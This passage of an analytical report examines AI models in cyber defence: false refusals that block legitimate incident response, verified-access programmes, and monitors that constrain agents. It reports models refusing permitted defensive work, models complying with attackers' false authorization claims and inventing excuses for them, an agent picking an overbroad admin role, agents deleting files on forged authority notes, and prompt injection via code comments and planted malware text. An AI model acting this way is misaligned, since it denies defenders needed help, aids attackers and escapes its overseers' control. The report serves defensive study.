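How much a false refusal harms defenders depends heavily on how prepared they are. Hugging Face works with open-weight models every day and has the hardware to run them. The hospital in the earlier example probably has neither the hardware nor the staff. If a provider blocked the hospital's responder from decoding the malware, someone would have to take the program apart by hand or the hospital would have to hire an outside firm, and its machines might stay compromised overnight.

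Timing also helped Hugging Face, because Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 only in mid-June, about a month before the disclosure. Forlini cites a comparison that put the model level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Earlier in the year, the team would have had to use an older model.

Organizations can test for refusals in advance. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises anyone who plans to use a commercial model in an incident to test it on real malicious material first, and to keep a local model available. The hospital would learn very little from testing with a clean demonstration log, because it would lack the attack commands and payloads that set off the filters.

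### Agents that stop partway

A person who gets a refusal can rephrase the request or do the job another way. Campbell and colleagues argue that an agent may be unable to do either, and could report that the task is complete while leaving a system exposed. They tested only single prompts, not agents, so this is a prediction.

Even low refusal rates add up over a long job. If each step has an independent 1% chance of refusal, an agent has about a 40% chance of at least one refusal in 50 steps. The study's much higher rates would make even a short job unreliable. At the rates in the table, an agent that makes one request each for incident response, malware analysis and hardening would get through all three without a refusal only about 30% of the time. This is only a rough illustration, because real refusals are probably not independent and the study's rates may be inflated.

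Agents may also need to state their authority more often than people do. Developers commonly give a security agent standing instructions that describe its role and permissions. If the competition result about authorization holds for newer models, these instructions could cause more refusals.

Defenders can fix part of this by making the agent's software check for refusals as well as error codes. The software can then alert a person or send the step to another model. With that check, the hospital would at least know which of its forty machines still contained the intruder's foothold.

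### Inconsistent answers

Refusals are harder to plan for when the same task gets different answers. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the internet infrastructure company ran Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model available to selected partners, on more than fifty of its own code repositories. The partners' version lacked the extra safeguards on Anthropic's generally available models, but it still refused some legitimate work.

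Cloudflare describes one case in which the model refused to look for vulnerabilities in a project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment, even though the code was the same. In another, the model found and confirmed several serious memory bugs but would not write a demonstration exploit until Cloudflare framed the request differently. Cloudflare also notes that an identical request can produce different results between runs.

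These examples don't show how often false refusals happen, but they involve a 2026 model doing real defensive work. They also suggest that testing a model once before an incident isn't enough, because a request that worked in a drill might fail during the attack, or the reverse.

Cloudflare argues that the refusals by Anthropic's model are too inconsistent to serve as a complete safety boundary, and that any generally available model with strong cyber capabilities needs safeguards in addition to refusals. If those safeguards include request screening, ordinary defenders could face more blocks than Cloudflare did.

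The security company CrowdStrike sees a possible use for refusals. Its *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, published in October 2026, proposes "Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery", in which a reaction from a model's safeguards during security work may point to a weakness that defenders should investigate. This is a vendor's claim about its own method.

How useful refusals are for finding flaws depends on how much more often models refuse when the code is flawed. Suppose a company submits 1,000 pieces of code, of which 20 contain a serious flaw, and the model refuses on half of the flawed pieces and 5% of the others. It would refuse on 10 flawed pieces and 49 sound ones. About 17% of the refusals would involve flawed code, compared with 2% of pieces chosen at random. That would help an analyst decide where to look first, though most of the refusals would still be on sound code.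 Cloudflare's experience suggests repeating each request before giving a refusal much weight as evidence of a flaw. Attackers who obtained the code could also use refusals to look for flaws.

### Moving to models without provider safeguards

Defenders who meet too many refusals may switch to models they can use without a provider screening their requests. Cisco Talos recommends at least preparing to switch. It argues that frontier models used to be far enough ahead to justify the friction, but that open-weight models have since closed most of the gap in reasoning. It singles out Anthropic's Fable as a model that has become both more capable in cyber work and more restricted.

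Cisco Talos describes several ways to get an alternative, each with its own drawbacks:

- An organization can run a model on its own hardware, but buying the processors can take months and few security teams have the specialist staff.
- It can put a model of its choice on a hosting company's servers. Dedicated capacity is often scarce, and shared servers may bring the provider's filters back.
- It can keep using a commercial model and automatically send refused requests to a smaller model that it controls. The two models may interpret the same request differently.
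- An industry could fund a shared model for its members. They would have to agree on rules, and an attack on the whole sector would have everyone using it at once.

Cisco Talos accepts that these models should have safeguards, but wants the defending organization to control them. This would have let Hugging Face's investigators continue without asking anyone. It would also make each organization responsible for restricting its own staff and agents, including organizations with little experience of doing so. The AI provider would no longer see the work and could not intervene if someone misused the model.

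Forlini reports that David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, concluded from the Hugging Face case that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese models handle easily. A month earlier, the administration had imposed the export controls on Fable 5 after the bypass and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about its cyber safeguards. Providers therefore faced pressure to tighten their safeguards in June and loosen them in July.

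Sacks's argument is strongest for work that an open-weight model can do about as well as a commercial one. GLM-5.2 could evidently analyse Hugging Face's log, so blocking that work on a commercial model gained little. The case doesn't show that GLM-5.2 could match the best commercial models at finding new vulnerabilities or chaining exploits, and blocking those tasks might still deny an attacker useful help.

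### How much weight the costs deserve

In providers' defense, most routine work goes through. The models in Scale AI's study answered nearly 88% of requests, and Anthropic leaves code review, patching and alert triage open to everyone. This is less reassuring for emergencies, because the requests most likely to set off a filter contain live malware and attack commands, and defenders have a lot of both right after a break-in. In an overall refusal rate, a student's firewall question counts as much as an investigator's request during an intrusion.

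Campbell writes that models seemed somewhat more willing to help with urgent incidents, when the user described damage that had already happened. But the effect disappeared once the prompt contained attack words or mentioned authorization, and he gives no figures.

Providers can also point to the less restricted access they offer verified defenders. OpenCode's trouble ended once it had that access, but by then the team was already investigating an attack. A security company will probably know about such programmes and apply in advance, but a small hospital may learn of them only when a model refuses to examine its malware, and would then have to apply during an incident.

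The effect of false refusals on breaches is the hardest to judge. Hugging Face removed the intruder and OpenCode continued its investigation, and neither company claims that a refusal let the attacker do more damage. Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals may give attackers an advantage, but they report no outcomes. Researchers could test this better by giving similar teams the same simulated intrusion, randomly assigning them restricted or less restricted models, and comparing how long each team took to remove the intruder and how many machines it lost.

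Individual organizations could start by auditing their refusal rates, as Cisco Talos advises, but a count alone could mislead them. An analyst who gets around a hundred refusals in thirty seconds each loses 50 minutes in total, while a single refusal that halts an investigation until morning delays the work far longer. Organizations would therefore also need to record how long each refusal delayed the work and whether anyone finished it.

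## Controlling access: verified users and products that hide the model

A provider could avoid many false refusals if it knew that the hospital's responder was entitled to investigate the break-in. The responder can say so in the prompt, but an intruder could make the same claim. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore make part of the decision about whether to help outside the conversation, by verifying users' identities before relaxing the model-layer controls or by building products in which users never prompt the model.

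### Why a prompt can't prove permission

Defenders and attackers can send the same words, but only defenders have permission, which depends on facts such as who owns a server or what a contract allows. Anyone can claim permission, so a provider that wants to verify it must look for evidence outside the conversation.

The first premise holds for many single requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from someone preparing a patch or an attack. The premise holds less well for long conversations, because users reveal their intent. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, describes a man who asked a model for a tool to flood a network with traffic, supposedly to test the protection on his home network. He later complained that his bots weren't connecting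 and mentioned Android TVs. He seemed to control nearly 2,000 of them. The model then objected repeatedly, but it had already built the basic tool.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the general case for the second premise in their 2024 AI Snake Oil essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is phishing, where an email lures the reader to a harmful page or attachment. The email can be ordinary, and the attacker never has to show the model the harmful page, so the only way a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails is to refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a few exceptions for content that is harmful no matter who has it, such as sexual abuse imagery of children. Ransomware built to cripple a hospital is arguably close to an exception too, since so few people have a legitimate use for it.

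Agents can now see much more context than a chatbot could in 2024. An agent on the hospital's network could read the equipment inventory and confirm that a server belongs to the hospital. But whoever controls the machine also controls what the agent reads, so an intruder could write a false inventory.

Cisco Talos provides the best evidence that claims of permission are easy to make. It collected prompt logs that malicious users of coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor had left behind. Most of the time, the user claimed to be allowed to do the work, and the model complied. Some said they owned the equipment, and others called the job a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws, or a capture-the-flag contest, a hacking game on practice systems. Some put the claim in files that the model would read at the start of every session. Talos found no sophisticated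 tricks for getting past the models' safeguards.

In one case, a man wanted to email tens of millions of addresses from unrelated datasets. The model called the plan "phishing-adjacent" but dropped its objection when he claimed that the addresses belonged to former members of his own website. It also invented an innocent explanation for the datasets' names, though the data contradicted it.

Cisco Talos could study only people careless enough to leave logs, and it doesn't report how many requests the models refused. The logs therefore show that an unverified claim of authorization can work, but not how often. They also seem to conflict with the student competition data, in which mentioning authorization made refusals more likely. The findings could both be right, because the same claim may make some models too likely to comply and others more likely to refuse, and neither response helps a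 provider tell defenders from attackers.

### How much evidence context carries

One objection is that the conversation does contain some evidence of permission. Someone who uploads a private codebase with years of internal history probably works for the company that wrote it. The value of such evidence depends on how much more often defenders have it than attackers do:

odds of an attacker, given the evidence = prior odds × (share of attackers who show it / share of defenders who show it)

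If attackers and defenders are equally likely to claim permission, the claim doesn't help a provider tell them apart. But suppose, using invented figures, that 40% of defenders' requests come with a private codebase and only 4% of attackers' do. The odds that a request with a private codebase comes from an attacker are then a tenth of the odds for all requests. The real effect could be large enough that a provider should take it into account.

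Context helps some defenders more than others, however, and it can also help attackers. The hospital's responder might not benefit from it, because hospitals mostly run commercial software whose source code they have never seen, but a thief with stolen source code would. A captured piece of malware is almost no evidence of who is holding it, since its author has a copy too.

The argument supports looking beyond the prompt, but it doesn't show that checking identity is the best way to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on defences where attacks land, such as email scanners. They also think reviewing an account's whole history for misuse is much easier than judging each query as it arrives. A reply to their essay, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts that many controls belong outside the model but rejects any blanket rule against placing them inside it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's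 access programmes are consistent with that view, since both still apply some model-layer controls to approved users.

### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, alongside its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The pilot was meant to reduce friction for defenders, but it prohibited stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and destructive or unauthorized testing.

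In April, OpenAI announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added higher access tiers. The highest offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less, which could analyse compiled software without its source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the user and their level of access as well as the model. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models do towards verifying who uses them.

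Since August, OpenAI has offered two access tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue removes request screening from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI recommends it for malware analysis, incident response and checking patches. The models' trained refusals remain, so Sol may still decline to test a live production system. Daybreak Red offers models trained to refuse less, for work such as exploit validation and vulnerability research. The hospital's responder could probably decode the malware with Blue but might need Red to reproduce the exploit.

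OpenAI verifies applicants' identities, monitors their use, restricts them to approved purposes and has them make legal attestations. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must pass a government ID check. Since September, they have also had to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey, which is much harder to steal remotely than a password. Members who don't comply keep ChatGPT but lose trusted access. In April, OpenAI also warned that it might limit the use of permissive models on third-party platforms, where it may know less about the user, and under zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store a customer's conversations.

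In November, OpenAI added another model, which its *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as trained to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which draws on reporting by CyberScoop and TechCrunch, only a limited number of Red customers received it at first. OpenAI tightened its platform-layer controls as it released this more capable model, adding identity and account security requirements, more monitoring, and more frequent check-ins from the model to OpenAI during high-risk work.

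### Anthropic's programme

Until October 2026, Anthropic ran Project Glasswing, which let organizations that secure critical software use its Mythos models, and the Cyber Verification Program, which reduced safeguards on other models for vetted security teams. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced an expanded three-tier programme that combines the two. The announcement also says that the safeguards on Anthropic's generally available models "block most cyber work".

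The table shows the tiers as they stood in early December.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, vulnerability triage and validation | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development, building offensive tools | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids, to test them |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
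| User limit | None by default for organizations | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion and physical damage. It also warns that its classifiers may block work that a tier allows. The hospital could decode the malware under Defense Access. But reproducing the exploit might count as vulnerability validation, which that tier covers, or as exploit development, which requires Red Team Access.

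The checks become stricter with each tier. An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without recognized industry credentials must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with offensive security certifications. It must also supply a client reference or similar proof of work from the past 12 months. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

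Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data so it can monitor for misuse, although organizations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption. Retention could be a problem for the hospital, whose logs may contain passwords and patient information. Anthropic plans to let eligible organizations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control.

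### What the tiers changed in Anthropic's test

Anthropic tested the tiers on CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage cyber operations. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each of ten challenges five times under each set of safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) report the results.

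| Access | Attempts blocked at some point | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| No safeguards | Not applicable | 67.6% |

The benchmark tests attacks, so the blocks under Defense Access are mostly what Anthropic intended. These blocks don't show how often the tier interrupts a malware analyst, which matters more to most defenders. The sample is also effectively small, because five attempts at the same challenge are likely to have similar results. The 67.6% figure for no safeguards must come from a different number of attempts, since 50 attempts can't produce it.

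In the Red Team test, the model completed 68% of attempts, about the same as without any safeguards. When OpenAI switched off screening for GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, the model still refused nearly all advanced requests because of its training. The two tests used different tasks, but they suggest that Anthropic relies mainly on screening to restrict this kind of work, while OpenAI built more of the restriction into Sol itself. Someone who got into a Red Team account under false pretences might therefore face almost no refusals from the model.

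### Applying in the middle of an attack

In October, Anthropic aimed to respond to applications within seven business days. By December, it had cut the target for Defense Access to two days. Reviews for Red Team Access were taking longer than their two-week target because of high demand. Applicants for a higher tier receive a lower one while they wait, if they qualify for it.

Approval in two days is a big improvement but still too slow for many incidents. Hugging Face finished its AI analysis of the intruder's actions in hours. The attackers who targeted OpenCode reportedly kept trying for 48 hours without a break, so an application sent at the start might have been approved only as the attack ended.

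The hospital may also face delays before and after the decision on its application. Only an owner or administrator of its Anthropic account can apply, and that may be someone in purchasing who is off duty when the responder needs help. After approval, most of Anthropic's products for organizations also require an administrator to turn on access for the right people. If the hospital uses Claude through a cloud provider, Mythos models become available about five business days after approval. An applicant who is turned down must wait seven days to reapply.

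Organizations can avoid most of this by applying before they need access. Hospitals already make arrangements with outside incident response firms in advance, and they could get verified in advance too. A provider could also offer temporary access for low-risk work, such as decoding malware, to organizations whose identity it can confirm quickly. Attackers could try to abuse this process, but they would gain little if the temporary access excluded exploit development.

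### Who gets left out

Even a good check turns away some legitimate users. Suppose 10,000 defenders and 100 attackers apply, and the check approves 95% of the defenders and 5% of the attackers. Attackers make up about 1% of applicants but about 0.05% of approved users. However, the check also turns away 500 defenders and gives five attackers a model with fewer restrictions than the public version. Whether the check is good enough depends on what more those five can do with this model than with an open-weight one.

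Some exclusions are deliberate. In October, Anthropic said that it is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass the capabilities on or put them to other uses. It also considers whether someone, presumably a government, could compel an organization to share its access. By contrast, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (September 2026) counts defence and law enforcement organizations among roughly 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* adds NATO's communications agency, the EU's cybersecurity agency and Ukraine's digital ministry. These bodies defend networks that foreign states attack, so excluding them would weaken that defence. But some of their governments also conduct cyberattacks, and an identity check can't ensure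 that the tools stay with their defensive teams.

Some other defenders are at a disadvantage because they can't prove enough to get access. A researcher without an employer can't get Anthropic's Red Team Access, however good their record. A small hospital may qualify for Defense Access but never hear of it. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support, with priority for organizations with limited security resources. The initiative includes a training pilot with an information-sharing body whose members include public hospitals.

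Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raises the broader concern that selective access lets AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. OpenAI said in April that deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves would be neither practical nor appropriate, and that it prefers objective criteria and automated checks. Clear criteria limit favouritism, but OpenAI still writes them. The Vanguard USA reports that some researchers already think the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them behind attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

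### Stolen and shared accounts

Verification confirms who applied for an account, but someone else may be using it a month later. Approved accounts attract thieves because they have fewer restrictions, and a thief also gains the owner's good reputation with the provider.

API keys, the secret codes that let software use a model, are a particular weakness because they often work for anyone who has a copy. The intruder at OpenCode reached such keys. In Anthropic's developer console, Red Team Access and Specialized Access work only with API keys turned off, so a thief couldn't use a stolen key to reach those tiers. Defense Access still allows keys, so a thief could use one to get help with malware analysis or validating vulnerabilities. Anthropic currently requires Defense Access users to replace their keys at least every seven days, which limits the use of a stolen key to a week at most. From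 15 December, the tier will no longer allow long-lived keys. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) describes the replacement, in which software receives short-lived credentials that work only for specified purposes.

Both companies also require stronger sign-in methods for some or all approved users. These methods make it harder to steal access remotely but do little to prevent sharing, because an approved employee can sign in properly and then run a friend's requests. Anthropic limits this risk in its higher tiers by capping the number of users, restricting access to the team named in the application, and requiring background checks and devices that the organization controls. Applicants attest to many of these measures themselves, though Anthropic's developer console enforces some, such as the rules on keys.

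In April 2026, news outlets reported that unauthorized people had gained access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was then offering only to selected partners. The reports suggest that restricting a model to a short list of approved organizations doesn't guarantee that only they can reach it, though they aren't evidence that anyone used the model in an attack. For outsiders who reached the partners' version, the main remaining safeguard would have been the model's trained refusals.

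### What identity leaves unsettled

A provider can verify who the responder is without knowing which servers the responder may attack. The hospital might rent some of its systems from a supplier that forbids testing, or the responder might mistype an address and target another organization. A verified penetration tester could also have permission to test one client's website but not another's. The access programmes mostly deal with this by relying on users' promises. Anthropic, for example, asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

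A provider could check more directly whether the user controls the target. Before an agent tests a website, the provider could require the user to add a code to the site that only its administrator could add, as companies that issue website security certificates already do. This would work reasonably well for websites and much less well for a medical device or a captured program. An intruder who already controlled the site could also pass the check.

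OpenAI has moved towards limiting targets in a newer product, Daybreak Red Team, which is separate from the Daybreak Red tier. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) reports that the product's agents test web applications within defined boundaries and that OpenAI says it controls which applications and addresses they can reach. This should prevent some accidents if the boundaries are set correctly, but it can't by itself establish that the customer had the right to include a particular application.

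Providers can compensate partly by watching what approved users do. If an account verified for a hospital starts asking about the networks of a dozen banks, a reviewer has good reason to investigate. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this kind of account-level review easier than judging single queries, and the need for it explains why both companies are reluctant to combine permissive models with zero data retention. However, the review usually happens after the misuse, and reviewers may not notice a single unauthorized test among many legitimate ones.

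### Products that hide the model

Limiting a product's output makes the user's identity less important because the user has less to misuse. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to a model and can try to steer it towards harm. The company says the risk is much lower if the user can receive only a patch or a security alert. Anthropic offers no measurements to support this, but the reasoning is plausible. A person who can't write prompts can't rephrase a refused request, claim to own the target, or split an attack into harmless-looking steps.

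Claude Security, which Anthropic sells to its enterprise customers, works this way. An administrator turns it on and a user selects a code repository. Claude Mythos 5 then scans the code and returns a list of vulnerabilities, each with its type, severity and confidence ratings, and a suggested fix. The user can't ask Mythos to turn a finding into an exploit. To apply a fix, the user moves to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which runs on the models the customer already has. A person must approve each patch.

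Other companies can build on Anthropic's models for their own customers, but each service or product needs separate approval. Anthropic distinguishes these offerings by how close the customer gets to the model:

| Offering | What the customer can do | Status in October | Status by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Receive finished work that the security firm's staff have reviewed | Open to applications | Open to applications |
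| Constrained product | Use a tool built on the model, without directing the model or seeing its raw output | Not open | Open for Defense Access, with data retention |
| Unconstrained product | Prompt the model, or use any other tool that doesn't meet the limits above | Not open | Not open |

Anthropic opened these categories in an order that follows from its argument about direct access. In a managed service, a person at the security firm stands between the customer and the model. A constrained product replaces that person with a fixed interface, which is cheaper and faster, but nobody is there to notice a strange request.

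### Where an output limit can leak

**A vulnerability report is itself dual-use.** A company repairing a flaw and an attacker exploiting it both need to know where it is. Even a patch reveals the flaw, because comparing the code before and after the repair shows what was wrong. If the hospital is the only one running the software, the information is limited to people who can see its report. For a widely used open-source program, the report could help someone attack every organization that hasn't installed the repair. The attacker would still need an exploit, but could give the report to an open-weight model and ask it to write one. Products that confirm a flaw by exploiting it, as Daybreak Red Team does, may produce more useful evidence for both defenders and attackers.

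The risk therefore depends heavily on whose code the customer submits. Anthropic says that Claude Security scans "code you own", but doesn't explain in its announcement how it verifies ownership. Connecting a repository shows only that the user has a copy of the code, which could be stolen or copied from an open-source project. Requiring strict proof of ownership would block legitimate work, since companies have good reason to scan the open-source components they depend on. A provider might instead send findings about other people's software to the maintainers first, but the customer would know less about its own exposure while it waited.

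An attacker could also prompt the model through the submitted code, for example by hiding instructions in a comment to write an exploit in the field meant for the suggested fix. Anthropic says that it and its partners have measures to verify that the model stays within its intended scope. Those measures have to check the model's output as well as the customer's clicks, because the interface alone wouldn't stop an exploit from appearing in a text field.

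A fixed interface may also be a poor fit for a live investigation. Scanning code for flaws is a job with predictable steps and output. The hospital's responder has to follow the evidence, and each answer raises another question, such as why an account signed in at 3 a.m. or whether a strange file on one server also exists on the others. A product designed to return patches can't answer those questions. A constrained product for incident response could offer a list of common questions, but the intruder may have done something its designers didn't anticipate.

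A managed service would suit the hospital better, because the security firm's analysts can ask the model anything their access tier allows and send the hospital their conclusions. The hospital also wouldn't need to get verified itself. But the firm needs both its own access tier and separate approval for the service, which Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. The hospital would therefore have to find a firm that already has both, and rely on analysts who know its systems less well than its own responder does.

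## Constraining actions: isolation, permissions and review before execution

The hospital could also give its agent free use of a capable model but limit what the agent can do on the hospital's systems. Security engineers developed the main ideas behind these limits in the 1970s, when organizations began to share one computer among people they didn't all trust.

### Least privilege and the reference monitor

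In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. They value it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also narrows any later investigation, since fewer programs could have misused a given privilege. For example, an agent that decodes malware doesn't need the password to a patient database. If the agent doesn't have the password, neither a mistake nor a hostile instruction can make it use the password.

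Something has to enforce these limits. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force, describes a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of permitted uses. Anderson sets three requirements for any mechanism that does this:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it.
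- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson describes a Honeywell computer whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. The operating system and its supporting software also contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and security testers had repeatedly broken in.

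### Why a model can't be its own monitor

A well-trained model may decline to delete a patient database, which is useful, but its judgement doesn't meet Anderson's requirements. The agent's instructions, its memory and the files it reads all reach the model as one stream of text, so anyone who writes part of it can try to influence the model's decision. The model also doesn't consider every action, because a single script it decides to run may take thousands. And nobody can completely test a model with billions of parameters.

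In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) tested how models handle false claims of authority, using harmless file-deletion tasks. The agent's memory held a genuine note telling it to keep the files and a forged one, marked as coming from a higher authority, telling it to delete them. The agent's standing instructions didn't prohibit deletion. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro called the deletion tool in every trial. Without the false claim of authority, they called it in 0%, 36% and 62% of trials, respectively.

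Models did much better in a separate test with different prompts and an explicit ban on deletion, where only 1.76% of trials across 15 models led to a deletion call. The model's judgement therefore depends heavily on how the developer sets up the agent, whereas a reference monitor should block forbidden actions whatever the model decides. Leong, an independent researcher, corrected several headline claims in October 2026, and these figures come from the corrected version.

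### Isolated machines and network rules

An isolated machine limits what the agent can reach, and the limit doesn't depend on working out what a program is meant to do. For the decoding job, the hospital could set up a disposable machine with the captured malware and some analysis tools, but no network connection and no hospital passwords. If the malware ran and tried to contact its controller or spread to other computers, it would have nothing to connect to. A mistake by the agent would also damage only that machine.

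Isolation doesn't ensure that the agent's findings are correct. The model usually runs on the AI provider's servers, so the platform has to pass commands to the isolated machine and results back to the model. Any text the intruder planted in the malware, such as the false note about a backup job, comes back with the results and can still mislead the agent.

Reproducing the exploit requires a target, so the hospital needs a replica of the vulnerable server with the same software version and settings but invented patient records. A network allow-list specifies which addresses a machine may contact and blocks all others. Here it would contain only the replica's address, so an agent that tried to reach the live server would fail to connect.

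Saltzer and Schroeder explain why a list of permitted addresses is safer than a list of forbidden ones. If the hospital forgets to permit an address, the work stops and someone notices, whereas a connection to an address it forgot to forbid succeeds and may go unnoticed.

A network rule can check where data is going but often can't determine what the data is or whether it belongs there. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) notes that uploading code can be routine or a leak, depending on whether it goes to the team's private repository or a public one. A rule that permits the whole code-hosting site would allow both. A network rule also can't verify that the replica is accurate. If the exploit fails only because a setting on the replica differs from the live server's, the hospital may wrongly conclude that the live server is safe.

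### Credentials

The removal job has to reach live machines, so the hospital can't run the agent in full isolation or on a replica. Other systems will accept the agent's commands only if it has a valid credential, so the hospital can also limit what that credential allows. It could create an account that can disable scheduled tasks only on the forty affected machines and that stops working when the job ends.

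Short-lived credentials are an old idea. Saltzer and Schroeder describe passwords that expire or work only a set number of times, so that a stolen one is soon useless. Keeping permissions narrow takes more effort, because a broad role is easier to assign and rarely causes an error message. Anthropic reports that one of its agents, asked to set up read-only access to billing, chose a role with full administrative control. The company's action reviewer caught the mismatch.

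A system that receives a valid credential can identify the account and the requested action, and can block requests outside that account's role. But it can't determine whether the agent, the responder or a thief is using the account, or whether disabling a particular task is a good idea. If the credential expires during the clean-up, the work can be left half finished, as it can after a refusal. A warning before expiry, with renewal by a person, would reduce that risk.

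### Lists of permitted tools and targets

A permission list specifies which operations the agent may perform and on what. The list is fairly simple to write when the agent uses structured tools, such as one that disables a named task on a named machine. It is much harder to write when the agent has a shell, because a single command can start any program. *Tether* (2026), which describes a policy engine for agents that use a command line, argues that watching a program's calls to the operating system cannot, in general, show exactly how the program moves data. The engine therefore assumes that a command may have wider effects than it really does. This errs towards safety but presumably blocks some harmless commands.

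*Kairos* (2026) points out that checks built into an agent's own software don't cover a script that the agent writes and runs. Its monitor sits at the boundary of the isolated machine, so it detects the effects of both scripts and ordinary tool calls. It decides immediately on effects that the policy covers and leaves the others undecided until just before they become irreversible. *Agenra* (2026) presents a policy language in which the agent may propose actions but may not change the policy or issue approvals, a separation close to Anderson's first requirement.

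Leong tested a monitor of this kind in 1,350 trials. In 750 of them, the monitor rejected forged or altered records before they reached a model. In the other 600, agents tried 83 times to remove a file outside their permitted scope, and the monitor blocked every attempt. A simpler check of the file path would have allowed 34 of them. Leong describes the trials as a test that the rules work as written, not as evidence that they would withstand a determined attacker. A separate set of 473 attacks revealed one flaw in the monitor's code, which Leong patched.

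Scope rules can't prevent harmful actions that fall within the permitted scope. In the same study, files inside that scope disappeared in 31 of 42 trials when the harmful instruction came through an intermediary that held valid permission. A monitor would also approve the mistaken removal of the hospital's own remote-control software, because the agent has permission to delete programs from those machines.

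Automatic checks can catch some of these mistakes. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for industrial maintenance agents that rejects values inconsistent with a physical model of the machine. The hospital could similarly compare each program on the removal list with its inventory of approved software. This would catch the remote-control mistake if the inventory were up to date. The check would also flag the removal of an approved program that the intruder had taken over, so a person would have to settle some cases.

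### Review by a second model

A rule can establish that the agent may delete a file, but not whether the user wanted it deleted. OpenAI and Anthropic both use a second model to judge this before an action runs.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company reviews an agent's actions before they run. File reads, and edits inside the project folder, go ahead without review. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a reviewing model, which receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve an action, or the contents of files and web pages, where attackers can hide instructions. As a result, the reviewer can lack context it needs. If the agent decides to cancel a job that the user never named, for example, the reviewer can't check whether the agent looked the name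 up or invented it.

The first stage of Anthropic's reviewer is quick and errs towards blocking, and the second reasons carefully about whatever the first flagged. The second stage cut wrongful blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% on ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents. But it raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% on a set of real cases.

OpenAI's reviewer, Auto-review, checks agent actions that would cross the boundary of a sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions by agents at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After a denial, the agent found a safer route in 4 cases and asked the user in 3.

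Both companies have published error rates for their reviewers.

| Reviewer | Test set | Ordinary actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10,000 real actions at Anthropic | 0.4% | |
| Claude Code | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | | 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | | 5.7% |
| Codex | Real requests at OpenAI to act outside the sandbox | 0.9% | |
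| Codex | Synthetic actions that went beyond what the user wanted | | 9.7% |

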